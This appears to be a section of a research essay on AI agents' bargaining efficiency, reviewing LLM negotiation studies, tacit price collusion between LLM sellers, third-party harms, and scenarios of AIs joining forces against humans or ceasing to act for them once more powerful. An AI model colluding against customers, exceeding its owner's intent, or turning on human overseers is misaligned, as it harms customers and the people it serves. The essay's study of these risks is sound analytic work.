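A fight that does little harm to the agents may still do great harm to everyone else. Clifton distinguishes conflict that is harmful by the AIs' standards from conflict that is harmful by ours. Goldstein notes that data centres may be in cities, so attacking an AI there could kill many people while the AI survived elsewhere.

In the hidden-strength example, suppose each fight also costs outsiders 200. When the cost of a fight to each agent falls from 6 to 4, the outsiders' expected loss rises from 0 to 100. If the cost to each agent then falls to 0.1, the agents' own expected loss almost disappears, but the outsiders still expect to lose 100 because fights are just as common.

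One response is to give AIs more to lose. Goldstein suggests physical bodies, a territory of their own, or a published list pairing each human city with a computing cluster that humans would destroy in retaliation. He mainly wants to limit a war between humans and AIs, but these measures would also increase the AIs' losses from fighting. Small increases might not be enough. In the example, raising each side's losses from 4 to 6 ends the fighting, but raising them from 1 to 4 leaves fights just as common and makes each one more destructive.

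## Evidence on intelligence and efficient agreement

If greater intelligence makes bargaining more efficient, comparisons of people and language models of differing ability should already show signs of it. The results so far seem to conflict. In one recent test, the best language models captured 99 percent of the possible gains, while in another, fewer than 1 percent of deals were efficient.

Part of the confusion is that a negotiator can do better either by *creating value*, which increases the total gain from a deal, or by *capturing value*, which takes a larger share of that gain. Suppose a sofa is worth 500 to a buyer and costs the seller 300, and next-day delivery is worth 80 to the buyer and costs the seller 30. Adding delivery creates value by raising the total gain from 200 to 250. Raising the price from 400 to 440 only moves 40 from the buyer to the seller. The optimistic argument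 requires capable agents to be good at creating value, but an agent can be excellent at capturing value without making any deal more efficient.

### People and random traders

In a meta-analysis of negotiation studies, Sharma, Bottom and Elfenbein (2013) found that people with higher cognitive ability tended to reach deals with larger joint gains. Many researchers had believed that differences between individuals hardly affect how negotiations turn out. The finding supports the claim that intelligence helps, but only across the range of ability found among people, and a correlation of this kind can't show whether the remaining inefficiency would ever disappear at higher levels of ability.

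Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2019) gave people an intelligence test, separated the higher scorers from the lower scorers, and had the members of each group play repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas with each other. Both groups cooperated about equally often at first. Cooperation then became nearly universal among the higher scorers and fell among the lower scorers. The difference disappeared when another round was less likely and people therefore had less to gain from cooperating. Intelligence seems to have helped people recognise when a short-term gain would lead to a larger loss later, which is useful when nobody can enforce an agreement. But the players had no prize to divide, so the experiment doesn't test whether intelligent people settle more easily on one deal among many.

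An older experiment shows that some markets can be nearly efficient even when the traders have very little intelligence. Gode and Sunder (1993) replaced human traders with programs that made random offers. Any buyer or seller could make an offer at any time, and two of them traded whenever a bid was at least as high as an ask. When a rule stopped the programs from trading at a loss, they captured at least 97 percent of the possible gains in all five markets tested, about as much as people did. Without that rule, they captured only about half of the gains in one of the markets.

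Programs that make random offers do well here because they can keep trying and never hold out for a better price. If a buyer values an item at 90 and a seller's cost is 40, their random offers will eventually cross. The language models that Erdogan and colleagues tested in sealed auctions had only one attempt, and they sometimes lost more than a third of the gains from trade by demanding too much. A high efficiency score is therefore weak evidence of intelligence unless we know how well a simple program would have done at the same task.

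### A supply contract with known payoffs

Liang and Xu ran the largest comparison of stronger and weaker language models, with 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts. The nine models were a flagship, a mid-tier model and an older or smaller baseline from each of OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer and a seller had to agree on a quantity of goods and a total payment. The goods cost the seller 30 each, and the buyer could resell them for 60. Only the buyer knew whether average demand would be 80 units or 40, but both sides knew everything else, including the formulas for their profits. They took turns making offers for up to ten rounds, and earned nothing if they failed to agree.

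In the main experiment, each model negotiated with a copy of itself:

| | Baseline | Mid-tier | Flagship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiations that ended in agreement | 96.8% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Share of the first-best surplus captured | 91.0% | 96.4% | 98.9% |
| Deals that gave one side a loss | 19.2% | 0.6% | 0% |
| Average number of rounds | 2.75 | 2.93 | 3.25 |
| Share captured after discounting for delay | 65.4% | 68.0% | 65.3% |

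The *first-best surplus* is the largest total gain the parties could get if they shared all their information and made the best deal immediately. The flagship models came close to it, but they took longer, and their advantage disappears once gains are discounted for delay. Perfectly rational agents would have needed 1.25 rounds on average and kept 96.4 percent of the surplus after discounting.

How much this delay matters depends on how much value a deal loses each round. With a discount factor of 0.7, two extra rounds destroy about half of a deal's value, but software would rarely face such steep discounting. The figures without discounting are therefore probably the better guide for most purposes. When Liang and Xu removed discounting from the instructions, the models took 4.0 rounds instead of 3.4, but their deals were no more or less efficient.

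The averages also obscure what looks more like a threshold than a steady improvement. Google's baseline model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, captured 98.7 percent of the surplus, as much as some flagships. The other two baselines, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B, captured 84.6 and 89.8 percent and made nearly all the deals that gave one side a loss. They were the only two models that couldn't reason at length before answering. A model's tier accounted for two-thirds of the variation in efficiency that the experiment's design could explain, but only about 5 percent of all the variation between negotiations.

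The task also made it easy to capture most of the surplus. Because the resale price was twice the cost, the best order equaled average demand, which was 80 when demand was high and 40 when it was low. Ordering 70 when 80 was best would still capture about 95 percent of the surplus. Even if the two sides ignored the buyer's private information and always ordered 60, they would capture about 83 percent when demand was high and 62 percent when it was low. And because trade was worthwhile whatever the buyer knew, full efficiency was possible despite the private information, unlike under the conditions of the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem.

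### Deals with hidden preferences

Models do much worse when they have to find out what the other side wants. *From Chats to Markets* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) introduced AgenticPay, a set of 160 negotiation tasks covering online shopping, food delivery, taxi rides and flat rentals. The agents negotiated a price along with terms such as delivery speed, return policy or length of lease. Each agent knew how much it cared about each term but not how much the other side did, and was instructed to keep its own preferences confidential.

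The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 42.3 out of 100. The score rewards speed and an equal division as well as the gains captured, so this doesn't mean the model captured 42.3 percent of the possible gains. An equal deal that captures 70 percent of the maximum gain scores about 59 before a small deduction for time, while one that captures the full gain but gives one side 90 percent of it scores about 49.

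On average, each model's deals captured between 57 and 67 percent of the maximum total gain, and Gemini's captured the most. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came close to the maximum more often than the other models, in 21.2 percent of its deals, but it often divided the gain unequally and ran out of time in 7.5 percent of tasks. The five models rarely failed to agree, but they stopped after an average of 3 to 7 of the 20 rounds allowed.

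An agent that knew both sides' preferences could easily have found the best contract, because the terms didn't affect each other. The hard part was learning those preferences. Liu and colleagues had each agent estimate the other's limits and tactics before replying. When they removed this step from agents running on Qwen3-VL-32B, the score fell from 30.9 to 27.4 in tasks with one buyer and one seller, and from 23.2 to 17.5 in larger markets.

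*Mind or Message?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the bleakest figures. Pairs of agents negotiated job offers and supply contracts with five issues and five possible levels for each. Each agent had a private table of how many points each level was worth to it. The two agents wanted opposite things on some issues but cared about them to different degrees, so both could gain by trading concessions. On one issue, they wanted the same thing.

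The agents reached agreement in 96.2 percent of 160 negotiations. Only 0.7 percent of their deals were Pareto-efficient, and the average deal lost 20.5 percent of the available joint value. In 76.6 percent of deals, the agents even missed the best option on the issue where they wanted the same thing. The psychologists Thompson and Hastie reported in 1990 that people often make this mistake too.

Li and colleagues then calculated how a package picked at random from those acceptable to both sides would perform. It would be efficient 1.1 percent of the time and lose 24.1 percent of the joint value. The agents therefore gained only about 15 percent of the value that careful negotiation could have added to a random acceptable deal. On the issue where both sides wanted the same outcome, the agents did no better than chance.

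Deception explains little of this loss. The loss was 19.5 percent when Li and colleagues told agents to describe their priorities truthfully and 21.6 percent when they let agents misrepresent them, a difference that could be due to chance. The agents mostly failed to work out what their partners wanted. After a negotiation, they could name their partner's top priority only 51 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent by guessing.

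Models also tended to assume that others shared their preferences. Li and colleagues showed a model the same transcript twice, changing only the model's own preferences. The model identified a negotiator's top priority 66.6 percent of the time when its preferences matched that negotiator's, and 51.6 percent of the time when they were the opposite.

Pairs that judged each other more accurately than average reached only slightly better deals, losing 20.0 percent of the joint value compared with 21.3 percent for the rest. Another likely reason for the losses is that the agents considered only about six of the 3,125 possible packages, since they proposed one per turn and settled after about six turns.

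Agents could explore more packages without trusting each other. If A is equally happy with two packages, it can propose both and let B choose. B has a reason to choose the one it prefers, and A learns from each choice where a trade might help. B may still hide its preferences to get a better deal later, but these tasks allowed the agents to explore more packages than they did.

### Why the results differ

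These studies disagree much less once we use one measure for all of them, the share of the largest possible joint gain or value:

| Task | What an agent knew about the other side | What they had to settle | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply contract | Everything except which of two demand levels the buyer expected | Quantity and payment | 91–99% |
| Five-issue deal | Nothing about its priorities | Five linked concessions | About 80% |
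| AgenticPay | Nothing about its priorities | Price and several other terms | 57–67% |

The other figures measure different things. A deal is either Pareto-efficient or not, so in the five-issue task, a deal that one small change would improve for both sides counts as a failure, just as a terrible deal does. Joint value in that task is the sum of the two sides' points, which they couldn't transfer to each other, so a deal can fall short of the maximum joint value and still be Pareto-efficient.

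Weaker models probably don't explain the low scores in AgenticPay. Its tests included GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which are newer than the GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro models that did so well with supply contracts. The tasks differed in at least two ways. The AgenticPay agents had more to learn about each other and more terms to settle. Nobody has run the same models on both tasks while varying these differences one at a time, so we can't say which matters more.

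In Erdogan and colleagues' trading tasks, full information helped almost every model once there were ten goods to exchange instead of two. This fits the idea that hidden preferences do the most harm when a deal has many parts.

### People, models and a simple program in the same game

Most of these studies have no human comparison, but *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) includes one. In it, 216 people played a trading game in groups of three, and language models then played from the same starting positions. Each player held chips of two, three or four colours. Everyone valued green chips at $0.50, but each player had private values for the other colours, between $0.10 and $1.00. Players took turns proposing swaps, nine in all, without talking to each other. People received their gains as a cash bonus.

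People and GPT-4o captured between 54 and 69 percent of the possible gains, depending on the number of colours, and Gemini 1.5 Pro captured 42 to 45 percent. With three colours, GPT-4o captured 62 percent and people captured 59, though they traded differently. People usually offered about as many chips as they asked for, while the models often offered many chips for a few. Other copies of the same model readily accepted these offers, but the trades sometimes left the model that made them without the chips it needed for a better trade later.

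A program written for the game beat them all, with 74 to 80 percent. It kept track of which valuations were still possible for each opponent and proposed whichever swap had the highest expected gain for itself. The other players often refused, but the program learned something about their valuations from each refusal.

This is limited evidence that better reasoning leads to more efficient trade, because the program played only against copies of itself. Those copies accepted any swap that gave them an immediate gain, as the program assumed they would. A more strategic player would sometimes refuse a profitable swap in the hope of a better one, or to disguise its valuations. Among such players, the program's method would be less accurate and trade might well be less efficient.

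Poor play doesn't explain all of the remaining 20 to 26 percent. Qian and colleagues measured performance against the best allocation that someone who knew every valuation could arrange, and they point out that no decentralised bargaining with private information can guarantee that much. For comparison, the best possible procedure for one buyer and one seller with evenly spread valuations achieves 84 percent.

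The models in this study date from 2024. Qian and colleagues also tried two later ones, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini, but these couldn't reliably propose valid trades. A model can evidently become more capable in general and still have trouble following the rules of an unfamiliar game.

### Stronger agents and larger shares

The evidence that stronger models capture more value is clearer than the evidence that they create more. Liang and Xu paired GPT-5.2 with the weaker GPT-5-mini. The buyer got 35 percent of the surplus when GPT-5.2 was the seller and 52 percent when GPT-5-mini was. GPT-5.2 earned $931 on average as a seller, compared with $680 for GPT-5-mini, partly by holding out for longer. Mixed pairs were no less efficient than pairs of identical models, so the difference in ability mainly changed how the surplus was split.

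Ability didn't predict the winner when the models came from different companies. Alibaba's flagship, Qwen3-Max, kept only 27 percent of the surplus when it sold to the other two flagships, while Gemini 3 Pro kept 48 percent as a seller. Deals with Qwen as the seller were also less efficient, at 92 to 94 percent of the maximum. A generally strong model can therefore still be weak in one role.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested how a stronger agent affects real purchases. In December 2025, agents traded the belongings of 69 Anthropic employees, making 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in the version of the market that counted. In two parallel versions, each person was randomly assigned either Claude Opus 4.5, the company's frontier model at the time, or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. These differences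 are large relative to the median price of $12.

People represented by Opus also made about two more deals each than those represented by Haiku. Opus may have found trades that Haiku would have missed, but the agents were competing for the same goods and for buyers with limited budgets, so some of the extra deals may have replaced deals that Haiku agents would have made. Finding out whether Opus created value would require comparing the total gains in a market where everyone had Opus with those in a market where some people had Haiku. The owners didn't notice much difference. They rated deals by the two models as equally fair, and of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred what they got with Haiku.

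Instructions to bargain aggressively made no clear difference in that experiment, but instructions mattered a great deal in a competition that Vaccaro and colleagues ran. According to Liang and Xu, the competition involved 182,812 negotiations between agents following instructions from 286 people, and a warm manner helped agents in open-ended talks. These results may be compatible, since people competing to write the best instructions probably vary them more than employees do in an interview of less than ten minutes. Either way, the competition mainly shows the effect of instructions rather than capability.

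Agents' limited knowledge of their owners can also make bargaining less efficient. For Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and had a short chat with Claude about what they liked to read. Their agents then traded the books. When people ranked ten books, their agents' rankings agreed with theirs on 61 percent of pairs, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. Anthropic reports that the market fell short mostly because agents lacked information about their owners, not because they traded badly. Two agents can agree to a swap that looks good for both sides but leaves both owners with worse books, and bargaining skill can't correct this unless the agents also learn more about their owners.

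When Anthropic repeated these markets with different models and instructions, the choice of model again affected the negotiating results more than the instructions did.

### From these models to much more capable ones

Only some of this evidence compares agents of different capability at the same task. Li and colleagues' study doesn't, and comparisons between different companies' models mix capability with differences in training. The cleanest comparisons change one model at a time. Liang and Xu gave GPT-5.2 more or less time to reason, and found that more reasoning led to faster agreement but didn't change how the surplus was divided or its total before discounting. However, GPT-5.2 had little room to improve because it was already capturing about 98 percent of the surplus. Among Qwen3 models, larger ones made fewer deals that gave one side a loss.

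Many of the failures in these studies look like simple mistakes. Agents overlooked an issue both sides agreed on, accepted deals at a loss, or stopped searching after a few proposals. More capable agents would probably make far fewer of these mistakes, and the results with supply contracts show how quickly some of them can disappear.

Losses from hard bargaining may not follow the same trend. Current models often seem to avoid them by being accommodating. In Liang and Xu's experiment, theory predicted that an impatient buyer facing a patient seller would get about 13 percent of the surplus, but buyers got 40 percent. When the buyer was the patient one, theory predicted 91 percent and buyers got 71 percent. All nine models divided the surplus more equally than theory predicted. This habit makes it easier to settle on one of many possible deals, but developers could train it away if they rewarded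 agents only for what they win. Bergemann and colleagues saw something similar when they trained two models on example negotiations, which raised the models' share of the gains but made them close fewer deals. So a future agent might make fewer mistakes than today's models and still reach agreement less often.

The tests also leave out the situations where failing to agree would be most serious. An agent that didn't reach a deal usually just missed a gain, and neither side could attack the other, lock in a demand or grow stronger while they talked. The agents also couldn't inspect each other's code, though doing so might have helped them agree.

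A good average also cannot show that capable agents would *always* agree. In Liang and Xu's study, flagship models from different companies negotiated with each other 1,440 times and reached a deal every time. Even if all future negotiations were just like those, that record would still be compatible with a failure rate of about 0.2 percent.

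## Parties who are not at the table

Bargainers can capture every gain available to them and still leave someone else worse off. Whether an outcome is efficient depends on who counts as a party, and in most of the examples so far, only the bargainers have counted.

Suppose A and B dispute 100 units, and a fight would destroy 15 of them. A third party, C, holds 30 units of its own. While A and B are fighting, neither can spare the forces to attack C. If they make peace, they can combine their forces and take C's 30 units without losing anything.

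| Outcome | A and B together | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B fight | 85 | 30 | 115 |
| They settle and leave C alone | 100 | 30 | 130 |
| They settle and seize C's 30 | 130 | 0 | 130 |

Both settlements are efficient even when C is counted, because giving C more would leave A or B with less. The fight is inefficient, because A and B could have settled and left C alone, which would have made them better off without making C worse off. But C prefers the fight to the settlement in which it loses everything, so even if capable agents always bargained efficiently, third parties might have good reason to wish they didn't.

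### What C gains by joining the talks

Letting C negotiate doesn't help it much here. A and B together gain 30 by seizing C's holdings, so C can't offer the pair more than that. C could instead pay only one of them to stay out. If A and B would split the 30 equally, C could offer A 16. B would then lose its 15, so it could offer A 17 to rejoin, and the bidding could continue until C had offered everything it owned.

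C does better if seizing its 30 units would destroy 10 of them. A and B would then gain only 20, so all three would prefer a deal in which C handed over 25 and kept 5. C does better still if it can resist. If A and B would lose 35 units by attacking, they would leave C alone, and it would keep all 30 without negotiating. C's share therefore depends on what it can offer or threaten.

### Paying to prevent a sale

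Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti (1996), in *How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons*, studied sales that harm people other than the buyer. Their main example is Ukraine, which inherited 176 intercontinental missiles when the Soviet Union broke up. The United States and Russia had no use for the missiles but feared they would spread to other countries. Ukraine agreed to give them up and received large payments from both. In 1994 the United States gave it $350 million in economic aid and another $350 million towards dismantling the weapons.

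Suppose a seller has a weapon it doesn't need. X would pay up to 20 for it, but if X had it, X's neighbours Y and Z would each lose 30. If the seller deals only with X, they will agree on a price below 20. The sale is efficient for the two of them, but Y and Z lose a total of 60.

If Y and Z can take part, the seller can do better by not selling. It tells each neighbour that X will get the weapon unless that neighbour pays. Y and Z each pay just under 30, so the seller collects almost 60 and keeps the weapon. This outcome is efficient for all four, since a sale would have produced a gain of 20 and losses of 60. But nearly all of the gain from avoiding the sale goes to the seller, so Y and Z are hardly better off than if X had bought the weapon.

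The scheme works because Y and Z can't avoid the harm by staying away from the sale, or "escape to the moon", as Jehiel and colleagues put it. It also requires the seller to commit to carrying out its threat. X, Y and Z could defeat the scheme by all refusing to take part, but X would then have a reason to buy the weapon for just under 20.

Private information can make the result inefficient as well as unequal. Suppose everyone knows that X values the weapon at 70, but only X knows whether the sale would harm the others by 20 or 100 in total. If both are equally likely, the others will pay at most 60 to stop the sale, so the seller sells to X. Half the time, the sale does 30 more harm than good. Bidding can't reveal the harm, because it doesn't affect how much X is willing to pay.

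Jehiel and colleagues define efficiency as the greatest "total value for the involved parties". In their model those parties are the seller and the potential buyers, so someone living near X's test site would count only if one of them cared about that person.

### Sellers who avoid competing

Competing sellers who all keep their prices high gain at their customers' expense. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) showed that simple programs can learn to do this by trial and error, without communicating. The programs also learned to punish a rival that cut its price. *Tacit Algorithmic Collusion* (Schildknecht, 2026) repeated the experiment and confirmed that the programs earned 70 to 90 percent of the extra profit a monopolist would earn.

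Language models can reach high prices much faster. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had pairs of models set prices for 300 rounds. They told each model to maximise long-run profit, without suggesting collusion or mentioning that the rival was a computer. Prices still rose well above the competitive level. When the researchers inserted a warning about price wars into a model's notes, it charged substantially more. A later version of the study found similar results with GPT-5.2 at a high reasoning setting.

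Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, tested markets of four sellers running the same or different models. Each unit cost a seller 1 to supply. The competitive price, at which no seller gains by changing its price alone, was 1.33, and the price that maximised the sellers' joint profit was 2.05. Lee ran 11 mixtures of models 20 times each, for 200 rounds per run, and measured how much of the possible gain from collusion the sellers captured:

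| Models running the four sellers | Share of the possible gain | Average price |
|---|---|---|
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 92% | 2.08 |
| Four Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79% | 1.91 |
| Four Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 72% | 2.29 |
| Four DeepSeek Flash | 24% | 1.51 |
| One of each model | 2% | 1.41 |
| Four GPT-5 nano | −15% | 2.62 |

When the sellers move from the competitive price to the joint maximum, their customers lose about $138 for every $100 the sellers gain. Collusion in this market can therefore be efficient for the sellers but inefficient once customers are included. The customers could in principle pay the sellers, say, $120 to compete, but each customer would rather let the others pay. Competition law makes this payment unnecessary by forbidding agreements to collude, but it generally requires proof of an agreement, and these models never communicated.

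Customers don't necessarily benefit when sellers coordinate badly. The GPT sellers drifted to prices so high that many customers stopped buying, which left both sides worse off than successful collusion would have. In four runs, the Gemini sellers kept their opening price of 3.00 and earned less than half the competitive profit, while describing the situation as stable cooperation.

High prices may therefore come from poor reasoning as well as skilful cooperation. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, tested for the difference by copying a market partway through and forcing one seller in the copy to cut its price. If the sellers were sustaining a cartel, the rival should have responded strongly enough to make the cut unprofitable. Only one of the nine pricing agents that the researchers prompted but didn't train punished the cut. Most of the others followed rules that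 depended little on the market, such as staying near a familiar number. More capable agents might abandon such rules and compete harder, or they might learn to enforce a cartel. Lee's experiment can't show which would happen, because it used each company's cheapest model with reasoning set to a minimum.

Collusion also depends on how alike the sellers are and how many compete. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026), two patient agents running the same model set prices 22 percent above the competitive level. This markup fell to 10 percent when one agent pursued only immediate profit, and to 7 percent when one had less data about its rival's prices. The markup was 36 percent with three patient sellers and 3 percent with five. Pairing a larger model with a smaller one made almost no difference, so unequal ability may not protect customers.

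How a firm uses a model also affects prices. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) found that models kept prices high when they set a new price every round after seeing their rivals' past prices. Prices moved towards the competitive level when the models worked from summaries and revised their pricing plans only every 25 rounds.

Evidence from real markets mostly concerns older software. Lee cites a study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues, which found that in places with two competing stations, margins rose after both adopted pricing software but not when only one did. Telling language models not to collude may be inadequate. According to Lee, *Institutional AI* (2026) reports experiments in which outside enforcement reduced collusion between models but a prompt forbidding it did not.

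### People whose agents misunderstand them

A person can also lose from a deal that their own agent negotiates. Suppose a neighbour would gain 40 by playing loud music, and your agent estimates the harm to you at 20. The two agents agree that the neighbour will pay you 30, which leaves each of you 10 better off as far as the agents know. If the harm is really 60, you lose 30, and you and your neighbour are 20 worse off in total. Similar gaps in knowledge limited the book trades in Anthropic's Project Swap.

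Krier expects personal agents to learn their owners' preferences through long use, though he grants that they will never learn them perfectly. Owners can at least correct an agent, limit what it may agree to or replace it, which C and the customers can't do. But owners have to notice a mistake first, and they have little chance to check each deal when an agent makes thousands of small ones a day.

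Others may also exploit an agent's weaknesses. *Institutional AI* describes work by Affonso on how online platforms and sellers could each learn to exploit the biases of AI shopping agents. This would harm shoppers even though the platforms and sellers had not agreed to cooperate.

An agent may serve its owner's stated goal in a way the owner didn't intend. The firms in Fish and colleagues' experiment asked only for profit, and if a real firm gave its agent the same instruction, the agent might expose the firm to an investigation.

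### Animals, future people and threats

Some of those affected by a deal can't bargain at all. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) points out that many groups of people won better treatment by protesting, striking and arguing for themselves. Chickens can't do this, and people slaughter about 200 million of them a day. People who don't yet exist can't do it either, and developers could design digital minds that never object to their treatment.

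Parties who are not at the table benefit from bargaining only if someone at the table cares about them. Suppose it would cost a farmer 5 to improve conditions for his hens, and an activist would pay up to 20 for the improvement. The farmer and the activist can agree on any price in between. If the activist has only 3 to spend, there is no deal, however much the hens suffer, because their welfare affects the outcome only through what the activist is able and willing to pay.

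Forethought is nevertheless hopeful about trade between people with different values, because a minority can often get what it cares about by giving up little in return. Suppose most people want a pleasant, fairly familiar society, and a few want to create as much happiness as possible across the universe. The majority could have the Milky Way, and the minority could have all the other reachable galaxies. Each group would get almost everything it wanted. Groups can also share resources, for instance by creating beings who are both very happy and very wise, which would satisfy both those who value happiness and those who value wisdom.

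Such compromises work less well when each group's wants grow in proportion to the resources available and each wants to use them in its own way. Groups with similar values may have less to trade than groups with different ones. For example, two groups that want to devote everything to worship, but of different gods, may find it harder to compromise with each other than with environmentalists.

Threats could undo much of the benefit. In one of Forethought's examples, Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, so Alice can threaten to mistreat many animals unless Bob gives her resources. If Bob agrees, no animals suffer and the outcome may be efficient, but he is worse off than if Alice had never existed, like the neighbours who paid to stop the weapons sale. If he refuses and Alice carries out her threat, the animals suffer even though they had no part in the bargaining.

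The animals are worth threatening because Bob cares about them, so having a defender at the table can endanger them as well as protect them. Forethought argues that carried-out threats could destroy most of the value of the future on moral views that give great weight to suffering, even if the threats used only a small share of resources. It thinks preventing them is worth a lot of effort, even if that requires large sacrifices, but notes that little public research covers how to do it.

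### Whether peace between AIs would protect everyone else

The three-party example assumes that C is safe while A and B fight, which is often false. In the earlier example, outsiders lost 200 when the parties fought, and would have been better off losing 30 to a settlement. If peace between A and B would lead them to seize C's holdings with probability *r*, and a fight would destroy those holdings with probability *q*, C should want peace whenever *r* is less than *q*. A war between powerful AIs could be so destructive that humans should want to prevent it even at some risk of the AIs joining forces against them.

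Law can reduce that risk. If a court could make seizure cost A and B more than 30, they would leave C alone whether or not it joined the talks. If they wanted C's land for a project worth 50 to them, they would have to pay C at least the 30 it was worth to C. With a binding ban on selling the weapon, Y and Z would not have to make their payments. Property rights give outsiders something that others have to buy, and Krier hopes that AI agents would make those rights easier to use. For instance, a billionaire who wanted to close a public beach for a party would have to make an open offer to everyone who would lose access.

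These protections depend on courts that A and B can't ignore. If AIs became more powerful than any human institution, humans could be in C's position. Forethought expects human labour to lose its economic value after AGI arrives, which would leave people with less to offer. Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs legal rights, partly to give them a stake in keeping the courts working. Humans could also bargain early, while they still have more to offer and threaten, but any promise they received would have to bind the AIs even after the AIs had become much stronger.

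Forethought also warns against concentrating power in a few hands, because fewer moral views would then have anyone to bargain for them. Humans might not need much bargaining power of their own if some powerful AIs faithfully represented them. The humans' share would then depend on how well those AIs understood what humans wanted, and whether the AIs kept acting for them once they no longer had to.
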